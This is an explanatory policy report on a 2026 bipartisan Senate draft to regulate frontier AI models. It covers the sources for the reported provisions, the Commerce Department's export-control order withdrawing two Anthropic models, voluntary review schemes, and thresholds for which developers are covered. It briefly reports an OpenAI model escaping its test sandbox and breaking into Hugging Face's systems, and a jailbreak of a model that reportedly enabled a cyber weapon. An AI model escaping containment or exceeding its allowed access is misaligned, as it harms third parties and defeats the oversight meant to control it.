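# The 2026 Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune draft AI bill: proposed federal powers to demand proof of safety and block unsafe models

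## What the Senate draft proposed and how it is known

In 2026 three US senators, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, negotiated a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risks are those of mass casualties or very large damage, such as a model helping someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. The draft would put a duty of care on frontier model developers, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to others. The commerce secretary could request proof that a developer is meeting that duty and send government auditors to test its products. The US government could block the release of a model it judges unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also preempt, or override, some state AI laws.

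As of early December 2026, the senators had neither published the draft nor introduced the bill. The public knows about it from a few short statements by the senators and from reporters who spoke to Senate aides and lobbyists. Most of the detail comes from one reporter, Courtney Rozen of Reuters. On 11 September, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, Rozen (2026) described the duty of care, the blocking power and the override of state law. Three days later, in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Rozen added the request for proof of safety and the auditors. Rozen stressed in both articles that everything was still under negotiation, so the provisions are best read as a record of where the talks stood in mid-September.

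### The senators, Cantwell and the Commerce Department

Thune, a South Dakota Republican, is Senate majority leader and so largely controls which bills reach the floor. Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and decides when it holds a markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full Senate. Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was the senior Democrat in the talks. Her involvement mattered because ending debate on a bill usually takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Republicans had fewer than 60.

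The position of Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, was awkward for the negotiators. Rozen reported that Cantwell had "weighed in" on the legislation. A few days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) specified that she had given feedback in the past but was not part of the negotiations at that point. Cantwell opposed a light-touch approach, and she opposed replacing state law with a federal standard that was too weak. In a post on X that Rozen quoted, she said "meaningful legislation" would have to require scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making biological or nuclear weapons.

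The Commerce Committee oversees the Commerce Department, whose secretary would receive several of the new powers. Rozen mentions the department's "in-house AI safety researchers", who work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is a testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI is not a regulator, and it evaluates models for dangerous capabilities largely under voluntary agreements with their developers. The auditors in the draft could plausibly come from CAISI, but Rozen's sources did not say so.

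### From the July promise to the standstill

Aides told Roll Call that the draft builds on a bill about AI innovation and accountability that Thune and Klobuchar got through committee in the previous Congress (2023–2024).

Cruz scheduled a committee markup before the August 2026 recess but canceled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A photograph in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) shows OpenAI head Sam Altman leaving a meeting with Cruz on 29 July. The next day, Klobuchar told a hearing on fiber-optic permits and AI cyber threats that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*).

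In July, an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Settra (2026), in the newsletter *The Framework Podcast*, identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, also traces the attack to an OpenAI test and reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent Altman 16 questions about it. This was a different kind of risk from the weapons scenarios that Cruz mentions in public, but it gave legislators an example of a developer losing control of a model before releasing it.

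In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He said he left in part because people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The resignation got a great deal of attention in Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for a select committee on AI. His office's press release, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, presents the letter as a response to Coxon's warning.

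On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, published by the news site Semafor, that the senators might introduce their bill as early as the following week. Gold's sources called it the only viable option before 2027. Gold also reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving Senate staff feedback on draft text. This affects how much to trust later leaks, because it means a written draft existed and quite a few people outside the Senate had seen some version of it.

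Klobuchar had promised the bill some six weeks before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot have largely motivated it, although LaCasse, relying on Semafor, writes that it did. Gold's own account, that the warnings jolted lawmakers who were already working on the bill, fits the chronology much better. The resignation did add to the pressure to finish. OpenAI added to it too when its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, publicly asked Congress on 9 September for national safety rules, preferring "meaningful action over policy perfection".

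The talks lost momentum after about a day. On 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a dispute over how far the legislation should go, including concerns Cantwell had posted on X. Rozen's first article, published the same day, identified the short legislative calendar as another obstacle. The House planned to sit for only one week before the 3 November elections, and the Senate for three.

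Reports from the following week gave mixed signs of the bill's prospects. On Monday 14 September, Gold and Wu (2026) wrote in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that the talks could advance within days and that OpenAI was the most supportive industry participant. Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*, contrasted the president's opposition with Thune's remark about rules for frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me". Donald Trump said that day that existing law already gave the government the tools it needed. Rozen took this to mean that Trump would probably not sign a bill with new rules, so the measure was unlikely to become law even if Congress passed it.

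By Tuesday Thune was telling reporters that he thought the bill was the "right approach" but that he would have to see whether it got "any traction". His deputy, the majority whip John Barrasso, saw no solution ready for a vote. Cruz said his committee was working hard on a possible markup and asked, "do we get bipartisan agreement?" Several senators also told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day, which suggests the urgency had not spread far beyond the negotiators. On Wednesday Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for action before the elections "essentially shut".

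*Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) reported on 23 September that Thune had told Axios that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails and that the threats were real. But on 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed that the committee would not act before the elections. Cruz said that he was frustrated, that the two sides still had no agreement on the bill, and that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the session between the elections and the start of the new Congress.

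Other attempts to pass AI legislation in the Senate were also failing. A senator can ask to pass a bill immediately by unanimous consent, but a single objection defeats the request. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. Cruz himself blocked a Democratic bill at about the time his own talks stalled. On the day the talks were reported to be at a standstill, leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with Trump at the White House, which gave senators who doubted the need for a statute an alternative to point to.

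Punchbowl News, a Washington political outlet, wrote that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill but that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. Newsquawk's two-sentence summary, *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, attributes this account only to "sources". The summary is undated, but the headlines around it are from late October 2026, so it probably dates from after the standstill. It does not make clear when the senators had come close.

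### What the elections change

Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell released her own principles on 7 October, which included a role for the federal government in testing. These became more important when the November elections gave Democrats control of Congress from January 2027. Until then, they had looked like a minority member's counteroffer. Within days of the elections, Illinois governor JB Pritzker addressed a 200-point agenda that included AI safety to the incoming Democratic Congress, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* (2026).

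All three negotiators will lose the positions that made the talks credible. Thune will no longer be majority leader, Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, and Klobuchar will leave the Senate because Minnesota elected her governor. By custom, the senior member of the new majority chairs the committee, so Cantwell would decide whether anything like the draft gets a markup. She could still reuse large parts of it, and Thune and Cruz will still have votes. But senators would have to negotiate a new bargain, in which preemption would presumably be harder to obtain and testing requirements easier. Getting Trump's signature remains a problem for any version.

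The lame-duck session was therefore the original three senators' last chance to advance their bill while they still held the posts they had when they wrote it. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican with a competing proposal, had told Everett and Gold in September that passing an AI bill would likely be impossible in the lame duck as well. If the senators introduced the draft in December, it would lapse when the old Congress ended in early January unless both chambers had passed it.

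### The reported provisions and who vouches for them

The table lists the provisions separately because the evidence is stronger for some than for others. It also includes one more account, *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026), a short item published on 19 September by KFGO, a North Dakota radio station.

| Reported provision | Date and report | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care for AI developers | 11 September, Rozen (Reuters) | Two Senate aides |
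| Duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | 11 September, Rozen (Reuters) | One Senate aide |
| Commerce secretary may request proof of reasonable steps | 14 September, Rozen (Reuters) | A Senate aide and a lobbyist |
| Commerce secretary may send government auditors to test products | 14 September, Rozen (Reuters) | The same aide and lobbyist |
| Developers must work with government experts to verify and test models | 11 and 14 September, Rozen (Reuters) | Klobuchar, by name, on what an agreement must include |
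| US government may block the release of models it deems unsafe | 11 September, Rozen (Reuters) | A Senate aide and a person familiar with the talks |
| Federal courts have a role when the government wants to block a release | 11 September, Rozen (Reuters) | A Senate aide and a lobbyist |
| "Ongoing injunction power" for the Commerce Department | Undated, probably late October, Punchbowl, via Newsquawk | Unnamed sources |
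| States may not enforce their own laws on certain AI risks | 11 September, Rozen; 14 September, Rozen (Reuters) | Two Senate aides; later an aide and a second lobbyist |
| Coverage limited to the most advanced models | 11 September, Rozen (Reuters) | No source given |
| Focus on biological and nuclear threats | 10 September, Gold (Semafor) | Cruz, by name, on X |
| Developers must assess and report serious risks | 19 September, KFGO | No source given |

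Only two rows in the table rest on a named senator. Klobuchar's statement is the source for government testing, and Cruz's post is the source for the choice of risks. In the remarks that reporters quoted, none of the three senators mentions the provisions that would change the most, which are the duty of care, the power to block models and the override of state law. The public evidence for those comes from anonymous aides and lobbyists, who probably know more than anyone willing to speak openly but also have reasons to leak a provision, whether to test support for it or to defeat it. Rozen usually has two sources for a claim, and two Senate aides vouched for both the duty of care and the override, so the reports of those two provisions look solid as descriptions of what the negotiators wanted in mid-September.

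The articles provide less independent confirmation than their number suggests. Stan's article, for instance, credits Rozen's reporting for the terms of the bill. KFGO's item is the only one of these accounts to mention a duty to assess and report risks, which would add substantially to a duty of care, but it gives no source. The mention may reflect a real provision or a loose paraphrase of the proof request.

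It is also unclear from the reports who would hold the blocking power. Rozen names the commerce secretary for the proof request and the auditors, but for blocking a release both Reuters articles mention only "the U.S. government" and say that negotiators were still discussing how much power it would have. Punchbowl reports that the Commerce Department would have the power to use injunctions (court orders that forbid or require an action), a provision Anthropic objected to. Commerce may have held the blocking power throughout, without Rozen's sources specifying it, or the negotiators may not have settled the question in mid-September and may have turned to Commerce later.

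If Commerce held the blocking power, it would request the proof of safety, test the model and decide whether to block its release. If another part of the government held the power, Commerce would have to persuade that body to act on its findings, and the draft would need a procedure for sharing evidence, which no public account describes.

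## What the government could already demand or block

On 12 June 2026, three months before Rozen's sources described the draft, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its frontier models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. It used export controls, which restrict sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. Within hours, Anthropic had switched both models off for every customer worldwide. The government therefore already had a way to stop a model before the draft proposed another, and Trump has argued that it needs no new one.

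### The June order against Anthropic

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, shortly after the company released the two models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off the two models for everyone and left its other models running.

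Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Commerce's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can use one to tell a single company confidentially that it needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a proposed rule or public comment. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before.

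The letter covered people in the United States because the "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person there as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule does not treat citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign persons.

The order followed a dispute over a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable that could make a cyber weapon operable. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this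 had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It also complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

During the talks that followed, the government changed how much danger it would tolerate. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that White House officials at first told Wired they would allow a re-release only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could circumvent the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts thought this might be impossible. Anthropic had already written that no developer could currently promise perfect resistance to jailbreaks, and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry.

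The government first demanded unbreakable safeguards, but within 18 days it accepted a specific repair. On 26 June Commerce let roughly 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. By then Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak that prompted the order and was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for jailbreak severity. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company failed to meet its commitments. Other developers had no published standard they could use to work out what would get their own models pulled.

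Few officials had to agree to the order. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House hearing in July that it had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce.

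### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The order probably would not have survived in court. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order restricted nationals of every foreign country. Commerce also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

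The harder problem for Commerce is that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Someone who uses Fable sends a prompt and gets an answer, but doesn't see the model's source code or its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone would need those weights to run a copy. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

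Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. This seems a strong reply, since distillation is also slow and gives an imperfect copy.

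Rozenshtein is somewhat less critical of the government and calls the legal framework at least "facially plausible". He thinks export law applies most clearly to the model's weights, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mainly shut out the company's foreign staff, including researchers who might be needed to fix the problem. Export law might also cover particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, because it defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. The case for treating all remote use as an export is the weakest. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

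On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with developers in Canada, sued the government in Washington and asked a judge to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access, as its law firm, Spencer Fane, confirmed in a notice titled *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on the merits, so Commerce could send a similar letter and the legal argument would start over.

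Even if the order was lawful, export controls leave large gaps. They stopped Americans from using Fable only because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners. A developer that verified its users' citizenship or residence could release a dangerous model to US persons alone, and an American planning an attack could use it. The rules also exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely. Harvard Law Review's essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exemption, and a developer that had posted its weights for anyone to download would presumably have a stronger claim.

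Export controls also do not address what a model does during a developer's own tests, so restricting who may use a model by nationality would not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face.

### Review before release, if the developer agrees

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a voluntary way for developers to show the government their models early. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay*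 (2026) reported that an earlier version would have allowed 90 days.

The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone building a biological weapon could fall below it, although Cruz named biological and nuclear threats when he described the Senate's bill.

Trump also specified that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or government clearance for releasing a model. Within two weeks, Commerce imposed a license requirement on two models. The order did not prevent this, because the disclaimer limits only what that part of the order authorizes, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Under that later section, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that thought a review unfair could not use the order to sue.

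The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the arrangement could miss important models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. Outsiders have had little chance to judge the criteria or the length of the review. Gioino's *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (2026) reports that the administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework but did not publish it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had seen a draft and suggested edits. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework.

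How voluntary the review is depends on what happens to a developer that refuses. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. In other words, the June letter now served as a threat to developers that refused the voluntary review. The strength of that threat depends on the legal theory behind the letter, but a developer would have to risk losing its worldwide business to test it.

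OpenAI did not take that risk. On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small set of US companies and organizations that the White House had vetted. It had not planned this limit and added it at the White House's request. Lau and colleagues quote a leaked memo in which Altman called this a departure from the company's "preferred" way of releasing models. The government got the restricted release without a formal order, which left a court with very little to review.

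### The September accord

Trump and AI executives signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on Tuesday, 29 September 2026, and Trump posted the text that evening. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its designers intend. They also promised to make sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). An independent outside auditor would assess the controls, and a committee of each company's board would examine the auditors' reports.

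Like part of the draft, the accord would have someone other than the developer check the developer's safety work. But under the accord the company works with an auditor and its own directors read the findings, while the draft would let the commerce secretary send government auditors. The accord's steps concern controls and audits, and set no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back.

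Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it, although Trump mentioned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety. The only penalty for a company that broke its promises would be embarrassment, which would not apply to developers that never signed.

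The signatories said in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path toward self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier models unanswered.

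### Trump's claim that existing powers suffice

On 14 September, as the Senate talks were faltering, Trump posted, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" He added that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

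The June order is good evidence for part of this. The government used it to get two of the world's most capable models withdrawn in an evening, probably faster than it could have under any statute that required a hearing first.

The criminal side of the claim is weaker. In the June executive order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. Prosecutors can use those laws after an attack, mainly against the attacker. Officials cannot use them to test a model before its release or to stop a developer from releasing it.

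The administration had also tried using its power as a customer. In February and March Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. Such a label can cost a developer a lot of money, but the developer can still release its models to everyone else. The label also arose from a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models, so it set no standard for how dangerous a model may be.

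Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin struck the label down on 27 August and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin wrote of the evidence the government submitted to justify its actions, "The record is slim." A developer can therefore win against a national security claim. A June memorandum still gives the government a narrower version of this power by directing national security agencies to drop vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools.

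So Trump is right that the government can stop a model in an emergency, at least when the developer cannot separate its foreign users from its American ones. But none of these powers gives officials a reliable way to make an unwilling developer show evidence of safety before a release, or to block only Americans' access to a model. In practice, the powers work because developers give in. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that they are also blunt, because Washington has neither a standard way to evaluate models nor remedies proportionate to what it finds.

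Members of Congress who want a statute mostly complain about the lack of rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the administration was deciding company by company who gets access to new models: "No law. No process. No oversight." Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Some Republicans share the concern. Hawley told Roll Call he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally but wanted to "put a little more process around it" so it would continue.

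The fullest reply was a US Senate (2026) letter of 3 August from five Democrats, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner. They accepted that the June order might have addressed a real security concern, but argued that evaluating frontier models ultimately "requires a statutory framework". They asked the administration to answer nine questions within 30 days, including which officials decide, under what legal authority, how they tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and how a company can present evidence or appeal.

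The senators also argued that sudden shutdowns would push customers toward Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order. This argument is probably the weaker part of their case. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, though he agreed that the administration's unpredictability makes matters worse.

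The draft as reported would answer the senators' questions about legal authority and appeal fairly directly. Their question about jailbreaks and unacceptable capabilities is harder to answer, because Rozen's sources gave no test for when a model is unsafe. Officials could have called Fable unsafe in June.

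## Which developers and which risks the draft would cover

The draft would almost certainly have covered Fable in June, since Fable was among the most capable models on the market. It might not have covered the danger that worried Commerce, because the jailbreak concerned hacking and Cruz had described a bill about biological and nuclear threats. That would have depended on how the senators defined the risks, and no definition is public.

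### The reported scope

Little has been publicly reported about which developers the draft would cover. Rozen wrote on 11 September that the bill would apply to models "with the most advanced capabilities" and that the US companies with such models include Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Rozen's article three days later named only Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's omission is probably not significant, since neither article attributes the names to a source and they seem to be background rather than a list from the draft. The articles also leave unclear whether the bill would cover Meta and xAI, which signed the September accord alongside Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

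"The most advanced capabilities" could refer to a legal test of what a model can do, or it could be a reporter's paraphrase of a numerical threshold, which legislators often use to identify the most advanced models. The text that companies and advocacy groups saw in September may well have contained a definition. But any definition could have changed by the end of the month, when Everett and Gold reported the standstill and the senators still had no agreement.

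Read literally, the phrase describes a group of models that keeps changing. A model that leads the field in June may be middling by December, but it will be just as able to help someone make a pathogen. A bill that covered only the current leaders would stop applying to older models as newer ones appeared. A fixed threshold would keep covering the older models, but it would also cover more developers every year as training got cheaper.

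### Ways to draw the line

AI bills most often use a compute threshold, which means the law applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other major changes. A developer can estimate its total before it starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply, and nobody has to agree on what makes a model dangerous.

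Compute is only a rough proxy for danger. Better algorithms produce the same abilities with less computation, and a firm can copy some of a stronger model's abilities through distillation. A very capable model can therefore fall below the compute threshold.

Legislators can also decide which models to cover by the money spent on computation. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, targeted models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A fixed dollar threshold allows more computation each year because the same money buys more.

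A revenue test exempts start-ups and covers the firms that can afford auditors and lawyers, but a company's sales don't indicate what its model can do. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on federal AI bills, describes an "Ilya loophole". Under the thresholds in a House draft, the Great American AI Act, a laboratory with plenty of capital and no revenue could train frontier models without having any obligations under the bill. The name apparently refers to Ilya Sutskever, whose start-up Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product.

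The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Lori Trahan, would close part of this gap because its basic duties have no revenue floor. But its annual independent audits apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *HR 9925*. A laboratory funded entirely by investors would therefore still avoid the audits.

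Covering models based on their measured capabilities would most closely match what the senators say they fear. Trump's June executive order takes this approach to hacking, using a classified test. But the result of a test depends on how hard the testers try, and officials cannot know a model is covered until someone has tested it. They are unlikely to test a model from a firm they have never heard of. A developer would also have to pay for a training run before finding out whether the law applied.

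A statute can instead let an official designate the models or developers it covers. This method is the most flexible, since it could reach a tiny firm with an unexpectedly dangerous model, but it is also the easiest to abuse. The June letter to Anthropic was in effect a designation.

Most of these bills therefore let officials adjust a general line rather than name companies, and they differ in how far they trust the official:

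- Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new Commerce under secretary who could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. It mentions no power to lower them, so the under secretary could let developers out but could not bring new ones in.
- Under a 2025 Senate bill for an Energy Department testing program, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
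- An early version of SB 53 let California's attorney general update the definition of a large developer, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained. In the final law, the state's Department of Technology only recommends changes, starting by January 2027, and the legislature decides.

SB 53 also lists factors for the department to consider in making those recommendations. The test should be simple, outsiders should be able to verify the result, and developers should ideally be able to tell before training whether the law covers them. These factors favor counting compute and revenue over measuring capability, even though a model's danger comes from its capability.

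### Three invented developers under SB 53

SB 53 is a good example because it is in force and other legislators have borrowed from it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the Great American AI Act's key definitions largely match those in California, New York and Illinois legislation.

The law has two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a short report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. It must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and faces fines of up to $1 million per violation.

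The first of three hypothetical developers is a large American laboratory with $10 billion in annual revenue, which trained its best model with 5 × 10^26 operations. The second is an American firm with 30 people and $15 million in revenue. It used only 4 × 10^25 operations, but its model is as good as the laboratory's at helping someone design a pathogen. The third is a foreign company with $2 billion in revenue that used 2 × 10^26 operations and posts its model's weights for anyone to download. Its model can also give dangerous help, though it trails the leaders by several months.

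| Test | Large laboratory | Small firm | Foreign company |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Yes | No | Yes |
| More than 10^25 operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More than $500 million in revenue | Yes | No | Yes |
| Capability above a fixed level of danger | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capability on a par with the current leaders | Yes | Yes | No |
| Designation by an official | Official's choice | Official's choice | Official's choice |
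| SB 53, basic duties | Yes | No | Yes, on paper |
| SB 53, duties of large developers | Yes | No | Yes, on paper |

Every general test covers large developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the choice of test matters mainly for small firms, which have no obligations under SB 53. The California Legislature acknowledged this gap in the law, writing that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

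One remedy is a lower compute threshold. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a federal proposal that sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, and adds a $500 million revenue test. The small firm would count as a frontier developer under that threshold, but so would many firms whose models are no help to a terrorist, which is presumably why the proposal also has two tiers.

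The small firm could also skip most of the training by downloading the foreign company's weights and retraining them on biology, using very little computation of its own. The resulting model would have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, counting the original run. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The small firm probably has not used that much, and the foreign company did not make the modification, so it is unclear who would be responsible for the retrained model.

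The foreign company legally counts as a large frontier developer because SB 53's definitions contain no exception for foreign firms or for downloadable weights. The law counts a model as deployed once its developer makes it available for others to use, modify or copy, including by posting its weights. But only California's attorney general can sue for the fines, and collecting them from a company with no assets in the United States would be difficult.

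### The senators' competing lists of risks

The senators described the bill's target in different terms. Cruz posted that he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar, in a statement to Reuters, wanted government oversight of "the greatest risks posed by AI models", and in a statement to Gold she referred to "the risks posed by AI systems". Thune spoke of "more consequential threats" without naming any. Cantwell, who was not part of the talks, had added sophisticated cyberattacks to the weapons threats.

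These may be three descriptions of the same text, since politicians tend to pick the example that suits their audience. Cruz's list is the most likely to appeal to Republicans wary of regulation. One of Rozen's Senate aides mentioned a bad actor designing nuclear or biological weapons only as an example of the risks on which states could no longer enforce their own laws. The draft may therefore have listed more risks than Cruz's post suggests.

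In October, Cantwell expanded her list to include chemical and radiological threats, loss of human control, automated improvement of AI, and agents that escape secure test environments, according to *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats. Her framework would also require developers to report "unsafe recursive self-improvement", which Roll Call explains as a model developing itself or other models without human instruction.

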